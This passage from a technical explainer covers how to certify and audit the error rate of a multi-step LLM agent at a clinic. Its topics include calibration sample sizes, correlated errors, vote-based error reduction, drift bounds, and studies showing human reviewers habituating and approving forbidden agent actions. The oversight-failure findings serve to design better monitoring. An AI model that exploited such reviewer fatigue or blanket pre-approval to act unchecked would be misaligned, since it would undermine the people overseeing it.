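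The 0.006% comes from multiplying four small probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the chance of passing a milestone stays within its measured limit whatever happened before. If one hidden factor determines the outcome of all four milestones, the same forty failures support a bound of only about 9%. The clinic would have the same problem if it added a second checker to a step and multiplied the two error rates.

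### The smallest calibration set

The counts so far are for testing gates with fixed thresholds. Conformal prediction, which uses the labels to set the threshold, has a minimum sample size of its own. The threshold is finite only if α is at least 1/(n + 1), so

n ≥ 1/α − 1

An error rate of 0.25% per step requires at least 399 labels per step, or 7,980 for twenty steps, while a rate of 5% per run requires at least 19 labelled runs. The 400 examples that Ren and colleagues used to calibrate KnowNo would be just enough for one step's gate at 0.25%.

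These minimums give only the average guarantee. With 19 runs, the cutoff is the lowest of the 19 scores, and the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 38% of calibration sets. The two-number guarantee needs more labelled examples. If the cutoff is the lowest of n scores, the miss rate can exceed α only if none of the n scores falls in the lowest fraction α of the score distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^n. Requiring this probability to be at most δ gives the zero-failure count again, so the clinic needs 59 runs or, with δ split across steps, 2,394 labels per step. Conformal calibration therefore needs as many labels to set and certify the threshold as a zero-failure test needs just to certify it.

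At the minimum size, a single odd case determines the cutoff. If reviewers mislabel 1% of the cases, about four of the 399 have a wrong code marked as right, and the model probably gave those codes almost no weight. The cutoff then falls to nearly zero, and the gate triggers a question for almost every case. More data does not help as long as the share of wrong labels is above 0.25%. Whole-run calibration with KnowNo's score is also vulnerable to wrong labels, because at 1% per step, about 18% of twenty-step runs contain one.

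These mistakes make the agent too cautious, but in a zero-failure test, reviewers' mistakes can make it look safer than it is. If reviewers miss half of the failed runs, 59 runs with no reported failures show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### What the labels cost

Labelling a whole run may take as long as labelling twenty single steps, because the reviewer has to check every step the agent took on its own. This roughly fits the labelling times for KnowNo, where a three-step run took nearly three times as long as a single-step case. At one minute per step, the clinic's reviewers need about 20 hours to label 59 runs and about 800 hours to produce the 47,880 labels for separate certificates.

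Labelling a step also requires a realistic input for it, and for step 20 that input exists only after nineteen correct steps. If the clinic produces these inputs by carrying out complete runs and correcting the agent's mistakes, it needs 2,394 runs, about forty times as many as the whole-run route requires.

It could instead start the agent from prepared states, such as a stored request with the first nineteen steps filled in correctly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues leave the work of preparing these states out of their counts. Their results also assume that success rates measured from prepared states hold for the states an agent reaches in use, and they stress that the tests do not check this. They cite earlier work in which estimates from prepared milestones were lower than the success rates of complete runs.

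A whole-run certificate covers only one pipeline, which is the main argument for certifying steps instead. But whole-run certification takes only 1,180 step checks per pipeline, so twenty separate step certificates take fewer labels only if the clinic would otherwise have to certify about 41 pipelines built from the same gates. Replacing a single gate then takes 2,394 new labels, about twice as many as certifying the whole agent again, compared with 60 if the clinic uses a pooled record.

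A certificate for unaided runs needs more requests. To show that at most 5% of the forms the agent completes without help are wrong, the clinic has to check 59 unaided runs. If only 36% of runs need no help, as in the earlier example, the clinic needs about 165 requests to get 59. The reviewers still check only 59 runs, so the extra requests mainly add waiting time, along with the time staff spend answering the agent's questions.

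### Several steps from one run

One complete run supplies twenty step labels, so 100 runs supply 2,000. These labels carry less information than 2,000 independent ones if errors tend to occur together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a typical cause in software that decides how to tax a sale, where a wrong early classification can bias later decisions about the country, tax rate and exemptions.

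The loss can be calculated from the correlation ρ between errors at two steps of the same run. For N yes-or-no results with the same error rate p and the same correlation between every pair, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of their average as

(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With twenty steps and a correlation of 0.3, the last factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Twenty labels from one run therefore give about as much information as three independent labels, and the 2,000 labels give about as much as 300. If the measured error rate is 5%, its standard error is 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.5.

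Longer runs hardly help, because at this correlation a run can count as at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent labels. The clinic learns more by checking a few steps in each of many runs. Checking five steps in each of 400 runs also gives 2,000 labels, but these count as about 900 independent labels.

The correlation matters when the clinic pools labels from different steps, for example to calibrate a single gate for all twenty. If each step has its own gate, each gate's labels come from different runs, and the union bound holds under any dependence between gates. A zero-failure test of the whole agent counts runs, so the correlation doesn't affect it. But 100 clean runs show only that each step's error rate is below about 3%, whereas 2,000 independent labels would show that the average step error rate is below 0.15%.

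### The million-step experiment

A step error rate of 0.25% may not be hard to reach, even though it is hard to certify. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model complete 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with twenty disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves.

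MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt contains only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards responses that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning. It samples responses until one answer has k more votes than any other.

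The voting formula assumes that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree. In any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer, there are k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and this sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. So

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

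Raising this to the power s gives the probability that all s steps of a task are right. The table applies the formula to the clinic's agent, with 95% accuracy per vote, and to the twenty-disk puzzle, with 99.9%, roughly the accuracy Meyerson and colleagues found for short responses.

| Required lead k | Twenty steps, 95% accuracy | 1,048,575 steps, 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 36% | practically 0% |
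| 2 | 95% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The required vote lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used k = 3, and the first three votes decided most steps. Small steps are essential because votes count together only if they match exactly. If each call produced 10,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move, the formula would put the expected cost about 22,000 times higher than for single moves.

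### How far the result extends

The experiment tested only one whole run, and a single success shows with 95% confidence only that the system completes the puzzle at least 5% of the time. Any prediction that it would succeed again, or succeed on even longer tasks, depends on the formula and its assumption that votes are independent.

Meyerson and colleagues checked the assumption that errors are independent by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps. No step was wrong both times. But by the zero-failure calculation, the rate of double errors could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 314 steps in the full puzzle. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, about one step in the full puzzle would be wrong both times.

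In the full run, when MAKER accepted long responses and tried to repair bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding such responses removed some of these double errors. One step still took 18 votes to reach the right answer because the model kept misreading the top disk on one peg.

If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes errors more likely. A model that is right 40% of the time, with one rival answer, wins the vote 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of 3 votes, and 2% when it needs a lead of 10. *LEAD* (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places. Most steps had almost no errors, but in the larger puzzles the models o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few steps. No number of votes could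 get the system past these steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step with up to twelve disks. The hard steps often differed between models, so votes from several models might help.

A single such step is enough to ruin the run, but a random sample is unlikely to include one. If there are ten among a million steps, labelling 10,000 at random will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

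Even rare shared failures can limit how much voting reduces errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who normally err independently at a low rate but occasionally all enter a state with a higher error rate. Suppose the rates are 5% and 60%, and the shared state occurs on 1% of steps. The majority is then wrong on 0.74% of steps, compared with less than 0.01% for nine fully independent voters with the same average error rate. For the clinic, 0.74% per step could add up to almost 15% over twenty steps.

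Reliability is easier to guarantee when a component may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops a theory for networks of such components and explicitly excludes confident errors and correlated failures. Discarding suspect responses brings a system somewhat closer to this ideal, since the system only has to draw another sample to replace a missing vote.

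Steps in the Towers of Hanoi are also unusually easy to check. The prompt contained a strategy that determines every move, so Meyerson and colleagues could compute the right answer to any step and measure the model's accuracy without human labels. The clinic would have to pay a reviewer for each label, and someone would first have to divide the agent's work into suitable steps. The agent also writes summaries and chooses policies, and two good answers to those tasks may be worded differently.

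Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well a model executes a plan, not whether it can find one. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4.1-mini also had to divide multiplication problems into parts itself, with voting on both the divisions and the results. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

Voting can improve the clinic's agent, but the clinic still needs labelled examples to certify it. If the votes were independent and 95% accurate, requiring a lead of 3 votes would reduce the failure rate to about 0.3%. The clinic would still need 59 clean runs to certify a failure rate of at most 5%, and the agent would pass that test about 84% of the time.

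## Keeping the guarantee true after deployment

The guarantees so far assume that people answer the agent's questions correctly, that new requests resemble the calibration cases, and that nobody changes the system. If a clinic uses its agent for a year, all three assumptions will fail to some degree. Each failure raises the 5% error bound by an amount that grows with the number of steps or questions in a run.

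### Wrong answers from people

Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work, but the union bound supplies a simple correction. Let η be the share of questions that people answer wrongly although the right answer is among the options. A run can fail only if some prediction set lacks the right answer or if a person gives a wrong answer, so

P(run fails) ≤ ε + η × (average number of questions per run)

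The food-sorting robot arm asked an average of 1.74 questions per run. If people get 2% of the answers wrong, the permitted failure rate rises by 3.5 percentage points, from 25% to 28.5%. The formula holds even if the wrong answers cluster in certain runs, as long as η is the share of wrong answers across all questions.

The clinic cannot make up for human error just by lowering ε, because a stricter agent asks more questions. Suppose the clinic has measured these question rates.

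| ε | Questions per request | Bound if η = 1% | Bound if η = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| 3% | 1.6 | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 2.4 | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 5 | 6% | 11% |

If staff err on 1% of questions, the clinic can meet its 5% target with ε at 2% or 3%. If they err on 2%, none of these settings meets it.

### How accurate people are

An error rate of 1% or 2% looks optimistic for people answering an agent's requests for permission. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a rule the user had set. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55% of the forbidden actions. With a screen that stated the rule and the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 24.2%, but the median decision took 33 seconds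 instead of 16. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since people who saw the same facts in a plain log approved 32.5%. The study was too small to show that the screen's better layout made a difference.

If the agent's proposal is wrong for 10% of the clinic's questions, η is 2.4% if staff approve 24.2% of the wrong proposals and 5.5% if they approve 55%. Wrongly rejecting a good proposal takes time but does not add to the end-to-end error. The true values of η could be higher, because people who see a forbidden action half the time probably look more carefully than staff who rarely see one.

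Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to routine work. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that a value of η measured on fresh reviewers may not hold after they have answered many prompts.

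Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend over months. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. But the researchers had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

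If a reviewer's accuracy falls with workload, asking more questions can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 questions and then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further one. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of them. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. With the same curve, a nurse who answers 30 questions per shift would get 1% of them wrong, and one who answers 40 would get 6% wrong.

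Some users stop answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes this to the number of prompts. It links 105 of 290 reports to user review, and 80 of those 105 to users who had approved all actions in advance. If the clinic's staff did this, the agent would act on its own first choice at every step, and ε would no longer bound anything.

The clinic can measure η by mixing test questions with known answers into the normal workload. If staff answer 299 of them without a mistake, η is below 1% with 95% confidence. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) similarly estimates an imperfect automatic checker's error rate on a small labelled sample, then combines a confidence limit for that rate with the conformal bound. It multiplies the two success probabilities, which requires an assumption about how the errors relate. Adding the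 error probabilities avoids this assumption and loosens the bound very little when both are small.

### How drift adds up over the steps

Drift is a change in the requests, the documents or the system's behaviour after calibration. One measure of its size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a database used to return an outdated policy in 1% of searches and now does so in 1.5%, with nothing else changed, the total variation distance is 0.5%.

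Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the distribution of what happens next has shifted by at most d. Imagine an old run and a new run side by side, matched so that they stay identical for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most d, so they remain identical through all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)^T. The shift of the whole run is therefore at most

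1 − (1 − d)^T ≤ T × d

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this for a program whose model of its environment is slightly wrong. The probability of any event, including failure, can rise by at most the shift of the run. With twenty steps and d = 0.5%, the maximum increase is 10 percentage points by the simple formula and 9.5 by the exact one, so the clinic's 5% could become about 14.5%. To keep the increase below one point, d must stay below 0.05%. A change in the mix of incoming requests could raise the failure probability further.

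This is a worst case in which every difference turns a good run into a failure. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches their bound. In it, each step has a small chance of leading into a state with no way back. Drift usually does far less damage. If a new model words all its summaries differently, the total variation distance may be close to 100% even though the summaries are as accurate as before. For free text, the clinic also has no practical way to estimate d from its logs.

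### Weighting past runs by similarity

ToolChain-CRC, the run-level gate described earlier, replaces the worst case with an assumption about similar runs. Opoku and Banahene describe each run by a list of numbers, such as features of the request, the search results and the tool calls. Calibration runs close to the current one get more weight:

weight of run i ∝ exp(−distance to the current run / h)

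where h sets how fast the weight falls. With h = 1, three past runs at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Unequal weights leave less usable data. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is about 2 for these three runs. Opoku and Banahene require the weighted rate of accepted failures in calibration to be at most

α − √(ln(m/δ) / 2n_eff)

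where m is the number of thresholds tried. Given the weights, the joint error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

α + L × W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the weighted past runs would have to move to match the current ones. L is an upper bound on how much the failure rate can change per unit of distance.

The allowance for chance is large at the clinic's target. With 100 candidate thresholds and α and δ both at 5%, no threshold qualifies until n_eff reaches about 1,520, even if no accepted calibration run failed. In the live loop with retrieval and a counting program, n_eff averaged about 321.

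Nobody knows the quantities in L × W exactly, so Opoku and Banahene estimated them in an audit. They compared groups of 60 calibration runs with one another, measured how fast the failure rate changed with distance, and took the 90th percentile of these slopes, 0.246, as L. When they then made retrieval and tool use harder, the median margin, which combines the estimated drift term with the allowance for chance, was 67.5 percentage points. Added to an 8% target, this margin would permit failures in about three quarters of runs.

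After the change, the gate intervened in 97.7% of runs, so the joint error could not have exceeded 2.3% regardless of the drift. The measured joint error was 0.3%, which means that about 13% of the accepted runs failed. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning signal instead of an exact certificate, and recommend that the system abstain more or collect fresh calibration runs when the margin is large.

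A small margin is weaker evidence than a large one. In place of W, the audit uses the distance between the average features of old and new runs, which can miss a change. If half of the clinic's files get longer and half get shorter, the average length can stay the same. The features may also leave out whatever causes the new failures, as Opoku and Banahene acknowledge. And if the gate responds to drift by sending staff more questions, they may become less accurate under the extra load.

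### What survives a changed component

Some changes happen on a known date, so the clinic can decide beforehand which parts of its certificate to redo. In the table, "separate gates" means twenty gates calibrated on correct paths.

| Change | Separate gates | Whole-run threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt at one step | Redo that gate; keep the others if its right outputs look the same to later steps | Redo |
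| New model at every step | Redo all gates | Redo |
| A tool or database returns different results | Redo the gates that read them | Redo |
| Longer runs | Calibrate the new steps and divide the 5% again | Redo |
| New staff or a new approval screen | Keep the gates, measure η again | Keep the threshold, measure η again |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, likewise recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation when core behaviour or the robot's authority changes. A provider can also change a hosted model without the user deciding anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that ordinary change control does not catch a provider's new release, and requires the user to suspend the agent until the agent passes validation again. The clinic should lock the model version in its contract or settings if the provider allows it.

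Replaying old requests after a small change can reduce the number of new labels needed. Suppose the clinic edits a prompt to handle one insurer's new form, then replays 1,000 past requests to other insurers with the same stored documents and the same random choices. If the agent's actions differ in 12 of them, the true share is below about 1.9% with 95% confidence. Runs with identical actions have identical results, so the failure rate on those insurers' requests can have risen by at most about 1.9 points. If staff check all 12 changed runs and find no failures, that limit drops to about 0.3 points. Requests to the insurer with the new form still need a new certificate.

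*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) develops certificates of this kind. The developer declares in advance where an update should change behaviour, and the certificate limits how often decisions change elsewhere. The certificate needs no labels because it only compares two models, so it also counts improvements outside the declared area as changes. The limits for successive updates combine into a limit for the system's lifetime. By simple addition, six updates that each change decisions on at most 0.5% of requests outside the declared area could together change up to 3%.

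A quick comparison can also show whether full recertification is necessary. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes this for agents that choose from a pool of tools. After a change to the pool, the developer checks whether the search still lists suitable tools for a fixed set of requests, and repeats the full evaluation only if the lists have changed by more than a set amount. When the pool grew from 300 to 1,300 tools, the certified bounds in two test conditions fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 and from 0.22 to 0.19. The comparison would not detect a change in the model that picks from the list.

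### Repeated certificates use up confidence

Each new certificate has its own chance δ of being false. If the clinic certifies a new version every month with δ = 5%, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year can reach 60%. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, each certificate needs a δ of about 0.42%, which raises the number of failure-free runs required from 59 to 107.

If the clinic doesn't know how many versions there will be, it can give the k-th certificate a confidence budget of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The budgets start at 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and never add up to more than 5%. With no failures allowed, the first certificate needs 72 test runs, the second 94 and the twelfth 157. Versions that fail their test also use up budget.

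### An audit for the clinic's agent

Suppose the clinic handles 250 requests a week. It can check its 5% certificate as follows.

1. Write down what counts as a failure, which versions of the model, prompts and tools the certificate covers, and which error rate it assumes for staff.
2. Each week, draw 20 of the 250 requests at random, including those that the agent completed without help.
3. Have someone who did not work on these requests check every step, whether the agent or a colleague decided it.
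4. After each checked run, update a stopping test.
5. After 13 weeks, renew the certificate if at most five of the 260 checked runs failed.

The unaided runs matter in an audit because nobody else has looked at them. If the agent completes 36% of requests unaided and all its failures occur in those runs, an audit of only the requests that reached a person would find no failures. Checking whole runs also catches planning errors, wrong human answers and drift together, so the clinic can tell whether the total is within 5% without estimating each one separately.

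For the stopping test, the clinic starts with the number 1, doubles it after every failed run and multiplies it by 18/19 after every clean one. It stops the agent when the number reaches 20. Eight failures in the first 55 runs would be enough to stop it. As with the bets described earlier, if the agent's true failure rate is at most 5%, the chance that the test ever stops it is also at most 5%.

If the failure rate rises to 20%, the test needs roughly 35 checked runs to detect it, or about two weeks. At 10% it needs around 150 runs, or seven to eight weeks, during which the agent would fail on nearly 200 requests. The clinic should reset the number to 1 each quarter. Otherwise, after a quarter with 1% failures, the number will typically have dropped below 1/100,000, and the test would take far too long to detect a new problem.

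The renewal rule covers cases where the evidence is unclear. With six to about fifteen failures, the stopping test may not have triggered, but the certificate still lapses, and a person should review every form until the clinic has a new certificate. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% or more has less than a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that it passes at least once in four renewals a year is less than 4%. An agent that fails on 1% of requests passes about 95% of the time. Checking 20 runs takes almost seven hours a week at one minute per step.

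Signals that need no labels can give an earlier warning. The clinic can set limits in advance for the help rate, the share of unaided runs and the effective sample size, and pause the agent when any of these crosses its limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring the reviewers too, for instance to see whether they disagree with the agent less often over time or stop requesting more information. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else recheck long series of approvals.

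When the agent stops, staff take over all requests, including those in progress. They should also recheck the unaided forms sent since the last clean audit, because some failures will already have reached insurers. The repaired agent needs a new certificate with its own share of δ before it handles requests again.
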